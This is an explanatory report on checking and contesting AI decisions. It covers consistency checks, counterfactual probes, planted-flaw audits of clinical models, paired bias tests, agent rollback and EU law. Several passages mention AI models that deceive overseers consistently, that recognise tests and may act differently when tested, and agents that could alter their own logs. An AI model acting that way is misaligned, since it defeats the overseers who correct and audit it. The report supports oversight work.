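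Their measure is the profit a bettor can guarantee per dollar staked when she can't change the prices. In this case she stakes a third of a dollar on each of the three forecasts and makes 0.0334/3, or about 0.011. It also means that at least one forecast in the set must be off by that amount or more. Over 100 sets of 14 forecasts, the average ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, then, the worst forecast in a Mistral set was off by at least 19.9 percentage points.

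The more consistent models were also more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But the differences in accuracy were small, and some of the models may have learned the outcomes in training. All the questions were about stock returns, so the ranking may not hold for other topics.

These checks can find errors that repeating a question would miss. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so disagreement between runs would have revealed little. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in a single query, the inconsistency almost disappeared, so an overseer looking for contradictions should ask related questions in separate sessions. Irrelevant remarks, such as the user mentioning having had coffee that morning, made the model less consistent.

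Averages can hide this instability. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions. It found that rewording the questions usually had little effect on overall accuracy, but for some models and benchmarks, rewording changed whether the answer was right on more than 23% of the questions.

### Why forcing consistency doesn't ensure accuracy

Since consistency and accuracy often go together, Paleka and colleagues tried to improve forecasts by making them consistent. For each question, their system asked GPT-4o-mini related questions and replaced its forecast with the one the bettor would have chosen. It could then repeat the process on the corrected forecasts. The table shows the results on news questions after four rounds. Lower figures are better in every column.

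| Check used for correction | Violation of that check | Average over all ten checks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Negation | 0.036 → 0.004 | 0.046 | 0.201 |
| Rewording | 0.013 → 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Forecasts conditional on another event | 0.015 → 0.007 | 0.017 | 0.173 |

Each correction improved consistency on the check it targeted. But correcting for negation made the forecasts less consistent overall and less accurate, while the other two corrections brought small gains. Paleka and colleagues concluded that the method didn't reliably improve accuracy, or consistency on the checks it hadn't targeted.

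The betting example shows why accuracy can suffer. Moving both forecasts to the bettor's prices always improves their combined score, but it doesn't improve both forecasts. If the event happens, the forecast for its negation gets better, but the forecast for the event falls from 0.5 to about 0.45, so someone who asked only the original question gets a worse answer. The correction is a compromise between the two forecasts, and the rule contains no information about which was closer to the truth.

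The gains also don't carry over to other checks, because the system corrects each forecast separately. It adjusts the forecast for *A* using the negation of *A*, and the forecast for "*A* and *B*" using the negation of "*A* and *B*", so the two adjusted forecasts can still be inconsistent with each other.

Which corrections help seems to depend on the model and the task. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for statements of fact. Forcing a model's answers to agree raised its accuracy by 8.5 points on pairs of statements and their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points on pairs of paraphrases. Training the model to avoid exploitable bets, instead of adjusting its answers afterwards, made it more consistent and more accurate than a control model.

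Training a model only for accuracy has mixed effects on consistency. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting questions reduced a small model's consistency violations by 15% overall but increased its negation violations by 46%.

In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found a better way to decide between conflicting forecasts. They gave a second model the forecasts for a group of related questions, along with the evidence and reasoning behind each one, and trained it on past questions with known outcomes. This method improved GPT-5.1's Brier score by 9.3% and reduced three kinds of inconsistency by 82% to 90%.

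Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%. Adjusting the numbers to the nearest consistent set gave a similar gain of 2.8%, and asking an untrained model to reconcile them removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts 4% less accurate. So a rule can find a contradiction, but resolving it well takes information about the individual answers. The reasoning text supplied some of that information, though it was not a mechanistic explanation of how GPT-5.1 reached its forecasts. Averaging ten runs of GPT-5.1 improved its score by 6.6%, so much of the gain is available without reconciliation.

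### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Developers often ask a model to review its own work, and a model that applies the same standards both times might seem more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this idea on ten models and 491 concepts. In each test, a model tried to produce something with a certain property, then judged whether the result had that property. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question to make "none of the above" correct, then answered it. The researchers compared the models' consistency with how often they repeated clinical errors from a collection that doctors had confirmed.

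The more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for scores on a medical exam. They estimated that a model had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake if its consistency was 0.1 higher, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

This link is between models, but a single model was not significantly more prone to mistakes on the topics where it was more consistent. With only ten models, some other difference between them could explain the result. For instance, a model that tends to say yes would often approve its own work and so appear consistent. The study is also observational, so it doesn't show that making a model more consistent would make it repeat more mistakes.

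Much of the link came from one test, which measured whether a model would approve its own answer when the reasoning behind it was incomplete. Many of the clinical mistakes were also omissions, such as advice that left out when to seek urgent care. A model that omits something when writing advice may also fail to detect the omission when reviewing it.

This is compatible with Andrews and Sarkar's finding that consistent forecasters were more accurate. Forecasts that break the laws of probability must contain an error, so a model that breaks them less often has avoided some errors. But a model can approve its own advice because the advice is right or because it made the same mistake twice.

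*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) argues that developers should train models for consistency because several persistent faults, such as agreeing with whatever a user says, are forms of inconsistency. That might produce better models, but it would make the checks less useful to overseers, because a pass may then show only that the training worked.

### Acting on a violation or a pass

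When a violation rests on a sound rule and verified inputs, an overseer can stop relying on the whole set of answers and send all of them for review, including those nobody has complained about. She can't yet reverse the disputed answer. If a model refuses a defendant bail but would grant it to someone with a worse record, either the refusal or the hypothetical approval is wrong. The defendant has a good reason to demand a new decision but hasn't shown what it should be.

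The overseer can tell which answer is wrong if she can check one of them independently. In the chess example, a player who sees the checkmate after the rook move knows that Leela's second evaluation was right, so its first evaluation and its recommendation were wrong. It therefore helps to choose related questions whose answers are easy to verify. If the model gets those right and still contradicts itself, the error must be in the answer that nobody could check.

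A pass supports a narrower claim. If an overseer runs 3,000 randomly chosen checks and finds no violations, she can be 95% confident that the model would fail fewer than about 0.1% of checks chosen the same way. This result bounds how often the model contradicts itself on such inputs, not how often it is wrong. It is also weak evidence about inputs chosen to cause a failure, like those the genetic algorithm found.

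Adding more checks doesn't remove this limit. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every share price will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent, no matter which events they are asked about. A model that consistently deceives its overseers would pass the checks for the same reason. An overseer can use a passed check to decide which outputs to review first, but not as grounds for rejecting an appeal.

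## Can changing the input show that a decision was wrong?

Changing the input can show that a decision was wrong if the original input contained false information or information that should not have counted. Otherwise, it shows only what the decision depended on. Auditors can also make many such changes to look for faults across a whole model. In a recent test, this method found nearly every serious fault, along with many minor ones.

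### What a changed decision proves

Overseers can use counterfactual probes, which change one fact and hold the rest of a case fixed, in three ways.

| Use | What changes | If the decision changes | If it stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a record | A false entry becomes true | The model would not have made this decision on the true facts | The false entry made no difference, though the model may still be wrong |
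| Testing for a forbidden factor | Race, sex or another factor that the law excludes | That factor, or something that changed with it, affected this decision | This change alone made no difference, but a combination might |
| Mapping the model | Many facts in many cases | The model may have a fault that affects a whole group of cases | The search found no fault in the places it covered |

Changing the input indicates what the decision should have been only when the change corrects an error in the record, and then only by the model's own standards. If a model refuses a woman a loan but would approve a man with an otherwise identical application, the refusal may be unlawful, but the comparison doesn't show whether she would repay.

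An unchanged decision can also be evidence of a fault. Stewart gives the example of a tenant-screening system that penalises people for past evictions. If the score stays the same when a tenant changes "evicted for damage" to "evicted in retaliation for a complaint", the system does not account for a difference that matters.

The probe has to be run on the same system that made the decision. In the Austrian phone case, the information the agency gave the customer contradicted the assessment behind the refusal, so she would have learned nothing about the refusal by probing the version she was shown. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), she can demand the profile actually used if the national court confirms the discrepancy, and the agency must explain the difference. The judgment also treats the right to check one's data as separate from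 the right to an explanation.

Language models raise a further problem because they may answer the same input differently each time. Suppose a model approves an application in 60% of runs, whatever name is on it. If an overseer runs it once with each of two names, the decisions will differ 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) therefore collect many answers to both the original and the altered input. They then test whether answers to the two inputs differ from each other more than answers to the same input do. One comparison is enough for a conventional credit-scoring formula, because it always gives the same input the same score.

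### Planted flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested whether an AI system could find faults through queries alone. They trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Half predicted death within six months, and half predicted death or dependency. They then made three flawed copies of each, for 32 models in total. Each copy had one of these flaws:

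- **An underestimated group.** The model rated the risk too low for patients with a certain combination of features, such as women who had lost half their field of vision.
- **A reversed risk factor.** For example, drowsiness lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **An implausible step.** The risk jumped or dropped at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 159.

The steps and underestimates changed the model's log-odds by 1, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 73% or 27%.

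GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could submit invented patients and see the predictions, but not the model's weights or code. It was told which three kinds of problem to look for, but not that anyone had planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). All three misses were on the model whose reversed factor had the smallest effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the effective sample size is 24 models, and the 95% confidence interval is 80% to 99%. It listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful runs.

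The lists also reported many other problems, which Liu and Yang checked by program using a rule they had set in advance. To pass, a reported step or misjudged group had to change the log-odds by at least 0.25 on average, and a factor reported as reversed had to have an average effect in the wrong direction. They expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 655 of the 1,089 checkable reports (60%) did. They then looked at what the failed reports described.

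| Result | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the check | 434 | 40% |
| Failed: present on average, but too small | 412 | 38% |
| Failed: true of some patients only | 79 | 7% |
| Failed: not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports therefore described something real. GPT-6 Astra tended to report small steps and effects in certain kinds of patients, while the check measured average behaviour. But Liu and Yang chose these categories after seeing the results, so the 15% is less reliable than the 60%.

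The long lists make it hard to tell a flawed model from a clean one. GPT-6 Astra reported problems in 21 of 24 runs on the clean models, and its lists were longer for the clean models (17.3 problems on average) than for the flawed ones (10.0). The first problem it listed for a clean model passed the check in only 6 runs, and in 11 runs Liu and Yang could not find that problem in the model. They suggest having a program check each report against the model before a person reads it, which requires only more queries.

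Liu and Yang's own script found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed. But the script had advantages over GPT-6 Astra. Liu and Yang wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw, gave it a list of established risk factors, and had it measure problems in the same way as the check. They also improved it before the audits, after an earlier version found none of the planted groups in a trial run. GPT-6 Astra had to supply its own search method and medical knowledge, but its instructions named the kinds of flaw, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would find a kind that nobody had mentioned.

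Seeing the weights hardly helped GPT-6 Astra. It also wrote a formula to reproduce each model's predictions. For the two clean neural networks, its formulas accounted for 95.1% of the variation in the predictions when it had the weights and 94.7% when it could only query them.

An accurate description of a model can still be wrong about patients. GPT-6 Astra picked out 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, but only 11% held in patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of random pairs. A standard statistical scan of the training data produced a shorter list, and 28% of its relationships held. After Liu and Yang screened both lists against the training data, the rates were similar, at 33% and 30%.

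This limits what mapping can prove about a single prediction. In a real audit, the auditor has no clean copy for comparison. She might find that a model predicts unusually low risk for women with visual loss, but she would need data on what happened to such patients to know whether the model was wrong.

### Paired tests for discrimination

Researchers have long tested employers for discrimination by sending them identical applications under names that suggest different races. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran the same kind of test on 14 language models. Each model decided whether each candidate in 24,024 pairs should get a phone interview. The two candidates in a pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one.

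Only pairs in which the two candidates got different decisions carry information about bias. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White candidate succeeded in 953 pairs and only the Black candidate in 443, a difference of 510, or 2.12% of all pairs. Of the 13 newer models, seven favoured Black names by 0.6 to 3 percentage points, and six showed no clear gap after correction for the number of tests.

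These averages are a poor guide to any one applicant's case. Llama 3.1 8B favoured Black names the most, but its figures imply that only the White candidate succeeded in about 1,460 pairs. If causes other than race changed GPT-3.5-turbo's decisions equally often in both directions, then 443 of the 953 pairs that went against the Black candidate were not caused by a preference for White names. A rejected applicant therefore needs a test of her own case, preferably with several names for each group.

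Two later audits found no clear discrimination. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, and none of its 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) asked 17 models about patients who differed only in race and sex. In its main study, none of 1,386 comparisons was significant after correction. A smaller study of four models also found no significant differences, but could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. The choice of model and settings mattered far more than the patient's race or sex. The White male patient used for comparison got the high opioid dose in anywhere from 6% to 93% of responses.

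Young and Matthews also want auditors to report how often a model changes its answer when rerun on the same input. They cite a study by Bellibatlu and colleagues in which six models changed their answers in 2.5% to 23.7% of reruns. An earlier audit of emergency triage found that swapping the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Without a measure of each model's instability, the lower gender-swap figures might reflect only random variation between runs.

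The design of a test can affect a model's ranking as much as the candidates' names. When models ranked four candidates, Vohra and Ravikiran found that the advantage of being listed first was about as large as the largest effect of race or ethnicity they measured. When the candidates were identical apart from their names, the models always ranked them as equal and, when asked, usually described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference. But a test that a model can recognise as a test may not reveal how it treats real applicants.

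Probes can also find factors that a model leaves out of its own reasoning. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used language models to suggest factors that might affect decisions about jobs, loans and university places, and then to write, for each factor, pairs of applications that differed in it. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Its reasoning didn't cite religion, but treated the same level of debt as insurmountable in one case and as outweighed by other strengths in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often.

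To test the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour or penalise certain applicants without saying so. The method caught 34 of 40 such biases. The researchers stress that a detected factor is a candidate for further audit, not a finding of discrimination. Some factors, such as how formally an applicant writes, may be legitimate in some settings.

### When a change alters more than one thing

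Changing an applicant's name can change more than their apparent race. *AgentFairBench* (2026) reports that, among several models given such a test, one inferred lower status from 93% of the Black-coded names and another from none of them. No model inferred lower status from a White-coded name. A changed decision might therefore reflect perceived class or the name's familiarity, and separating these from race would take a different experiment.

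*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) warns against treating a model's association of a surname with an elite university as evidence about the model's decisions.

Other signals of race have the same problem. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared names, dialect, past conversations and explicit labels in 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. Changing the type of signal altered the models' answers more than changing the race it suggested. GPT-5.2's legal advice appeared to favour Black users with some signals and White users with others. A request written in dialect, for example, also differs in grammar and wording, which can affect the answer regardless of race.

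Someone whose loan depended on her name has grounds for review whether the model reacted to race, class or unfamiliarity, because a name shouldn't affect a loan decision at all. The distinction matters more to a researcher measuring racism, though the applicant would need more evidence to prove racial discrimination.

Changing facts in an application can also produce a person who is unlikely to exist. Arcuschin and colleagues used a language model to screen out changes that affected anything besides the intended factor, which removed 42% of the candidate factors. Even so, one of the remaining applications came from a Hindu named Miguel Garcia. A model's response to such a case may be a poor guide to how it treats real people.

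### A right to query the system

Stewart proposes a legal right to run such probes, called counterfactual interrogation. It would work as follows:

1. **Access.** Anyone who receives an adverse decision in which an algorithm played a material part has 30 days to request access.
2. **Testing.** She can submit up to 50 altered versions of her case to the version of the model that judged it. She sees the scores and rankings, but not how the model works. If the organisation hasn't kept that version, the law presumes in her favour.
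3. **Grounds for appeal.** She can appeal if a change that should be irrelevant reverses the result or moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. A shift of more than 5 points is enough if she is near the cut-off, and so are three changes that fit a known pattern of discrimination.
4. **Justification.** The organisation has to justify the difference, but the decision isn't automatically reversed.

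Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises the score to 0.71. Changing "Maria Gonzalez" to "Michael Gordon" raises it to 0.58, and replacing two older technologies with newer ones raises it to 0.69.

These results differ in strength. The new name changes both sex and ethnicity, and would not have got her through. The newer technologies are different skills, and an employer may have good reason to prefer them. The later graduation year is the best evidence of age bias, but with 25 years of experience, it implies that she started work about a decade before graduating. Stewart accepts that people will dispute which changes are irrelevant. Regulators would approve standard sets of changes, and adjudicators would settle the remaining disputes.

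The proposed thresholds could also produce many weak appeals. Stewart estimates that about 8% of changes would exceed a threshold of 20 percentile points and about 40% a threshold of 10. If the changes were independent, someone who ran 15 tests would have a 71% chance of at least one shift above 20 points, and someone who ran all 50 would almost certainly find one. An adjudicator would need to see every test the person ran.

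Another objection is that applicants could learn how to cheat. Stewart replies that 50 queries would cover less than 1% of the possible combinations in a typical system, and that testing for housing discrimination has not led to widespread gaming since it began in the US in 1968. But an applicant doesn't need to map the whole system. With six queries, halving the range each time, she can find out which of 64 possible incomes would get her a loan. This is less of a risk for a lender that verifies incomes. For fraud detection and national security, Stewart would let only licensed representatives or other intermediaries run the tests.

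Organisations could also cheat by making a system behave well whenever it detects a test. Stewart proposes surprise inspections with unfamiliar changes, logs that show whether the system handles tests differently, and penalties like those for rigged emissions tests. Vohra and Ravikiran's results suggest that language models may detect some tests even if nobody designed them to.

The query limit also helps protect trade secrets, since enough scores can reveal what a model does. GPT-6 Astra, which could test many invented patients at once, produced formulas that accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the clinical models' predictions. Fifty queries are enough to check a specific suspicion, but probably not to copy a complex model or to search it for unknown faults. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company can't refuse access just by claiming a trade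 secret. It has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

The same procedure applies when the information includes other people's data. An expert in the Austrian case thought the customer could verify the agency's account only if she also received a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. A counterfactual probe largely avoids this privacy problem because every query is a version of the customer's own file.

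## What must be in place before a wrong output can be reversed?

To get a wrong output reversed, an overseer needs a record of what the model received and did, a way to submit evidence, a standard for judging it, a reviewer with the power to change the decision, and an action that people can still undo. A sound challenge can fail if any one of these is missing. European law gives people explanations and some human review, but seldom the means to test a decision.

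### One warning letter, from notice to remedy

In 2019, Amsterdam proposed a system to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate. When a neighbour or rental platform reported an address, a model would estimate the probability that the owner was letting it illegally. The city had not deployed the system by January 2024. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used it to ask people what they would need to contest such a decision. They showed 21 people who had rented out their homes a mock letter accusing them of illegal letting. The letter warned of a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

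The owner first has to learn what she is accused of. All the participants most wanted to know why the system had flagged them. An information sheet listed the inputs that had raised the score, such as +3.87 for the street and +2.5 for whether the report was anonymous. The sheet didn't help because it didn't show what they had done wrong. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one said. They wanted a concrete reason and proof, and many also wanted to see the policy behind the decision. Stewart calls a failure at this step "opacity."

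To check the accusation, the owner needs the original report, the city's data about her home, and the score. The city must also keep the version of the model that produced the score, because it may have retrained the model since. Aler Tubella and colleagues would also record the circumstances at the time, which here might include whether she held a valid permit that day. For a language model, the record should include the full prompt, any documents the model retrieved, and its randomness settings, or a rerun may not repeat the original test. An owner who gets reasons but can't check them has what Stewart calls explanation without evidence. When records this thorough conflict with privacy rules, Aler Tubella and colleagues suggest rerunning the decision under monitoring, which can still reveal some violations.

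If the owner has a permit, she can send the city a copy, but if she never rented out her home, she has to prove that she didn't. Some participants began to question the system itself only in this second situation. People also need somewhere to submit their evidence, and courts can't meet that need alone. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, describe a French welfare system that flags 100,000 households a year for detailed investigation, and note that courts could not handle a universal right to contest. Most challenges therefore need a channel inside the organisation or at an independent body.

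The reviewer then needs a standard for deciding the appeal. Stewart calls an appeal without clear criteria a forum without standards. In the Amsterdam case, it matters most whether the city has to prove that the resident rented out her home or she has to prove that she didn't. If she has to prove it, she could lose simply because people don't keep records showing that they had no guests. Participants thought it was unfair that they should have to correct the AI's mistakes.

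A standard is of little use unless the reviewer has the authority, independence and time to apply it. Participants generally preferred a human reviewer, partly because they thought an AI could not change the result or deal with unusual cases. Many also wanted a third party, whom one participant described as "someone who is equally informed but who did not build the system". Stewart's five failures have no separate category for a reviewer who has clear criteria but no power or time. Yet reviewers often have little time. Stewart puts the cost of handling a US credit dispute at $5 to $10, which pays for only minutes of work.

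If the reviewer finds for the owner, the city has to withdraw the warning, refund any penalty and correct its records. One participant also wanted the reviewer to stop the system from flagging the same person again. Stewart uses the phrase "standards without remedies" for cases where a successful challenge leads to no correction. Some losses remain even after a full correction, and a few participants wanted compensation for their time. One suggested that the city contact owners before issuing a warning, to catch mistakes before they do harm.

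A wrong output can be reversed only when all five requirements are in place. If each were in place in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be in place in 59% (0.9⁵).

The interviews show what people think they would need, not which features lead to more reversals. The accusation was hypothetical, and 16 of the 21 participants had their rentals in the Netherlands or Spain.

### When an AI agent has already acted

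An AI agent's output is often an action, such as editing a database, sending an email or paying an invoice, so a challenge may succeed only after the action has caused harm. Delayed execution reduces this risk by holding an action for a set time or until someone approves it. A timed hold has to last longer than people usually take to notice a mistake. If half of all wrong payments are noticed only after three days, a 24-hour hold will miss at least half of them.

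Where a delay would be unacceptable, the system can save each change as a new version and keep the old one, along with the agent's instructions and the model version. A reviewer can then see what the agent changed and restore the old version (rollback).

Reversing a mistake gets harder as other work builds on it. Suppose an agent sets a price too high on Monday and the company notices on Thursday. Restoring the database to its state before the error would fix the price but erase three days of orders. Reversing only the agent's change would keep the orders, but the company would still owe refunds to customers who overpaid.

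Some actions can't be rolled back, such as publishing a secret file or sending an email that the recipient has already read. The company can then only send a correction or try to limit the harm, so it makes sense to let agents make reversible changes freely and to hold irreversible ones for approval. The company also has to keep logs and backups where the agent can't alter or delete them, because otherwise the agent could make its own mistakes permanent.

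Aler Tubella and colleagues discuss a similar choice for automated decisions in general. A system could check every decision against its rules before acting, but this could be slow and expensive. It might be cheaper to check only critical decisions in advance, or to check decisions only when someone contests them and accept penalties for any violations. Waiting for a complaint is reasonable only if a penalty or later correction can make up for the harm.

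### Systems designed to be contested

Aler Tubella and colleagues call the rules that monitoring software checks each part of a system against when someone contests a decision a "compliance contract". An organisation's lawyers and developers list the laws and policies that apply to the system, then turn vague requirements into ones a computer can check, as in the Lufthansa example. They write these rules in a formal language and discuss them with staff and, where possible, with users and regulators.

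For the Amsterdam system, one rule might be that an official must inspect a home before the city sends a warning. An overseer could check this from the records without interpreting the model. But an official could follow every rule and still reach the wrong conclusion, so the check can't establish whether the output was true. This matters more if a regulator has approved the contract, because the organisation could then defeat a claim that its decision was unlawful just by showing that it had complied.

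A later design relies less on rules written in advance. Dignum, Michael and colleagues (2025), in *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions*, treat an appeal as a dialogue in which the organisation has to justify its decision while the model stays a black box. The affected person can challenge the input, the model or the output. One of their examples concerns a loan for young people, and an exchange might go like this:

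1. The bank states that it should reject the application, and the applicant states that it shouldn't. This obliges the bank to give a reason.
2. The bank replies that she is over 18. She answers that the rules make an exception for unemployed people under 25.
3. The bank points out that her identity card gives her age as 26. She now has to show that the bank misread the card or that the card is wrong.

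The side that runs out of strong enough arguments loses the appeal. The applicant never has to explain the model, and the bank can't win by merely repeating its decision.

Someone still has to decide which arguments are stronger. Dignum and colleagues rank observed facts highest and bare assertions lowest, but the order of everything in between depends on the context. The hardest disputes would arise in that middle range, for example over whether a steady income outweighs a missed payment. They present the design as an idea for future research and don't report a trial with real appeals.

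### Evidence and outcomes in 168 legal cases

Stewart surveyed 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 for evidence that these requirements matter. All involved a harmful decision in which an algorithm played a material part. A case counted as successful if it ended in a judgment or an official finding against the organisation, a court order, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Ongoing |
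|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 resolved cases (93%) where they had some access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 (9%) where they had none. Other tables in the paper list 13 resolved cases without access, which hardly changes the result. The one success without access came in 2021, when California reversed mass lockouts from its unemployment benefits after public outcry and pressure from legislators.

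The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup after showing that its software filtered out older applicants. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a later birth date and otherwise identical details, and was offered an interview. That result pointed to age discrimination without any explanation of how the software worked. Eric Loomis, by contrast, challenged a Wisconsin court's use of a risk score in his sentencing and lost. He could not verify the score or compare his treatment with that of similar defendants.

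Stewart also tested whether explanations made a difference. Among cases with access to evidence, 92% to 94% succeeded whether the organisation had given a detailed explanation, a partial one or none. All four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence lost. This fits the view that evidence matters more than explanation, but the test is weak. Nearly everyone with access won, so explanations had little room to improve the result. The categories also overlap, because knowing the algorithm's logic was one way to qualify for full access.

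The survey can't show that giving people evidence would make them win. Stewart accepts this and attributes much of the gap to selection. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may grant access to documents more readily when a claim looks strong, and organisations often settle when damaging documents are about to come out. People with strong cases would then tend both to get access and to win, even if access made no difference to the outcome.

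The way Stewart found and classified cases could widen the gap further. The survey drew some cases from published enforcement actions, taking consent decrees, formal findings and settlements above $50,000. Most of these count as successes by definition, and government agencies have the power to demand evidence. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the access measure partly reflects how strong the case was.

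Stewart did all the coding, then coded 50 cases again two weeks later and reached the same verdict on access in 47. This shows the coding was stable, but the same person could make the same misjudgement twice. An independent coder who didn't know the outcomes would provide a better test.

The group without access is also very small. With 1 success in 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0% to 41%, still far below 93%. But 17 more cases without access and 31 with access were ongoing. In the unlikely event that all 17 succeeded and all 31 failed, the success rates would be much closer, at 64% without access and 72% with it.

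Evidence isn't always enough, either. Stewart attributes six of the failures, all lawsuits against online platforms, to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Stewart concludes that a challenger must first obtain evidence and then have a claim that the law recognises. These six cases are weak support for that conclusion. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court ruled on the scope of an antiterrorism law, not on Section 230, and it did so before the plaintiffs could obtain Twitter's internal documents.

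### What European law grants

The table shows what the main EU provisions offer a person who wants to contest a decision.

| Provision | Explanation | Evidence | Human decision | New decision | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | She can submit her views | Yes, on request | Right to contest, but no set procedure | 2018 |
| SCHUFA ruling | No | No | Extends Article 22 to some credit scores | Same as Article 22 | 2023 |
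| Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling | Yes | Partly, since she can check the data used | No | No | 2025 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | No | No | A person must be able to override the system | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Yes | No | No | No | August 2026, with a large gap |
| Digital Services Act, Article 17 | Yes | Partly, since the platform must state the facts it relied on | No | No | 2024 |
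| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | Yes, of the result | She can submit her own | Yes, in part | Yes | 2024 |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | No | She can submit her own | Not specified | Yes, but not binding | 2024 |

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects. When an organisation relies on a contract or consent to make such a decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Dignum and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how the organisation must handle the challenge.

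The Court of Justice of the European Union widened the right under Article 22 of the GDPR in 2023. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from the credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without that ruling, Article 22 might have applied to neither company, because the bank could argue that its staff made the final decision and SCHUFA that it had only supplied a number. Stewart notes that the court didn't address whether people may test the system.

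The court's 2025 ruling in the Austrian phone case rests mainly on Article 15, which entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind an automated decision. That information can reveal grounds for a challenge, but the customer still needs Article 22 to demand a new decision.

The GDPR may soon change. On 21 October 2026, EU member states agreed on a position for amending it (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The amendments were not yet law in late 2026 because the EU institutions still had to negotiate them (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

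Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a reviewer with real power. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that the people overseeing them can disregard, override or reverse an output. But this duty on companies doesn't entitle an affected person to a review. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duty from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for purposes such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products, it postponed the duty to 2 August 2028.

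One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it also covers decisions that a person makes based on a system's output. It has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but the 2026 amendments exempt high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, this exempts every hiring or credit-scoring system now in use, so the right may have little effect before December 2027. Even exempt systems must comply by August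 2030 if they are intended for public authorities.

The Digital Services Act offers the most complete route, though only for disputes with online services. Under Article 17, a service that removes a post or suspends an account has to give reasons and disclose any use of automation. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain to a platform free of charge. The platform has to reverse an unjustified decision promptly and can't decide complaints through automation alone. Under Article 21, users can then take the dispute to a certified outside body, but the platform doesn't have to accept its decision.

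These rights don't guarantee a timely answer. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)* (Arimont, 2026), a question from a member of the European Parliament to the European Commission, cites an investigation by HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse. HateAid found that proceedings were often still undecided after 90 or even 180 days, and that the success rate of its internal complaints fell from 24% in 2024 to 7.2% in 2025. Most of its complaints were about illegal content that platforms had left online, and a post can spread widely long before a 90-day review ends.

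## Do appeals correct wrong decisions?

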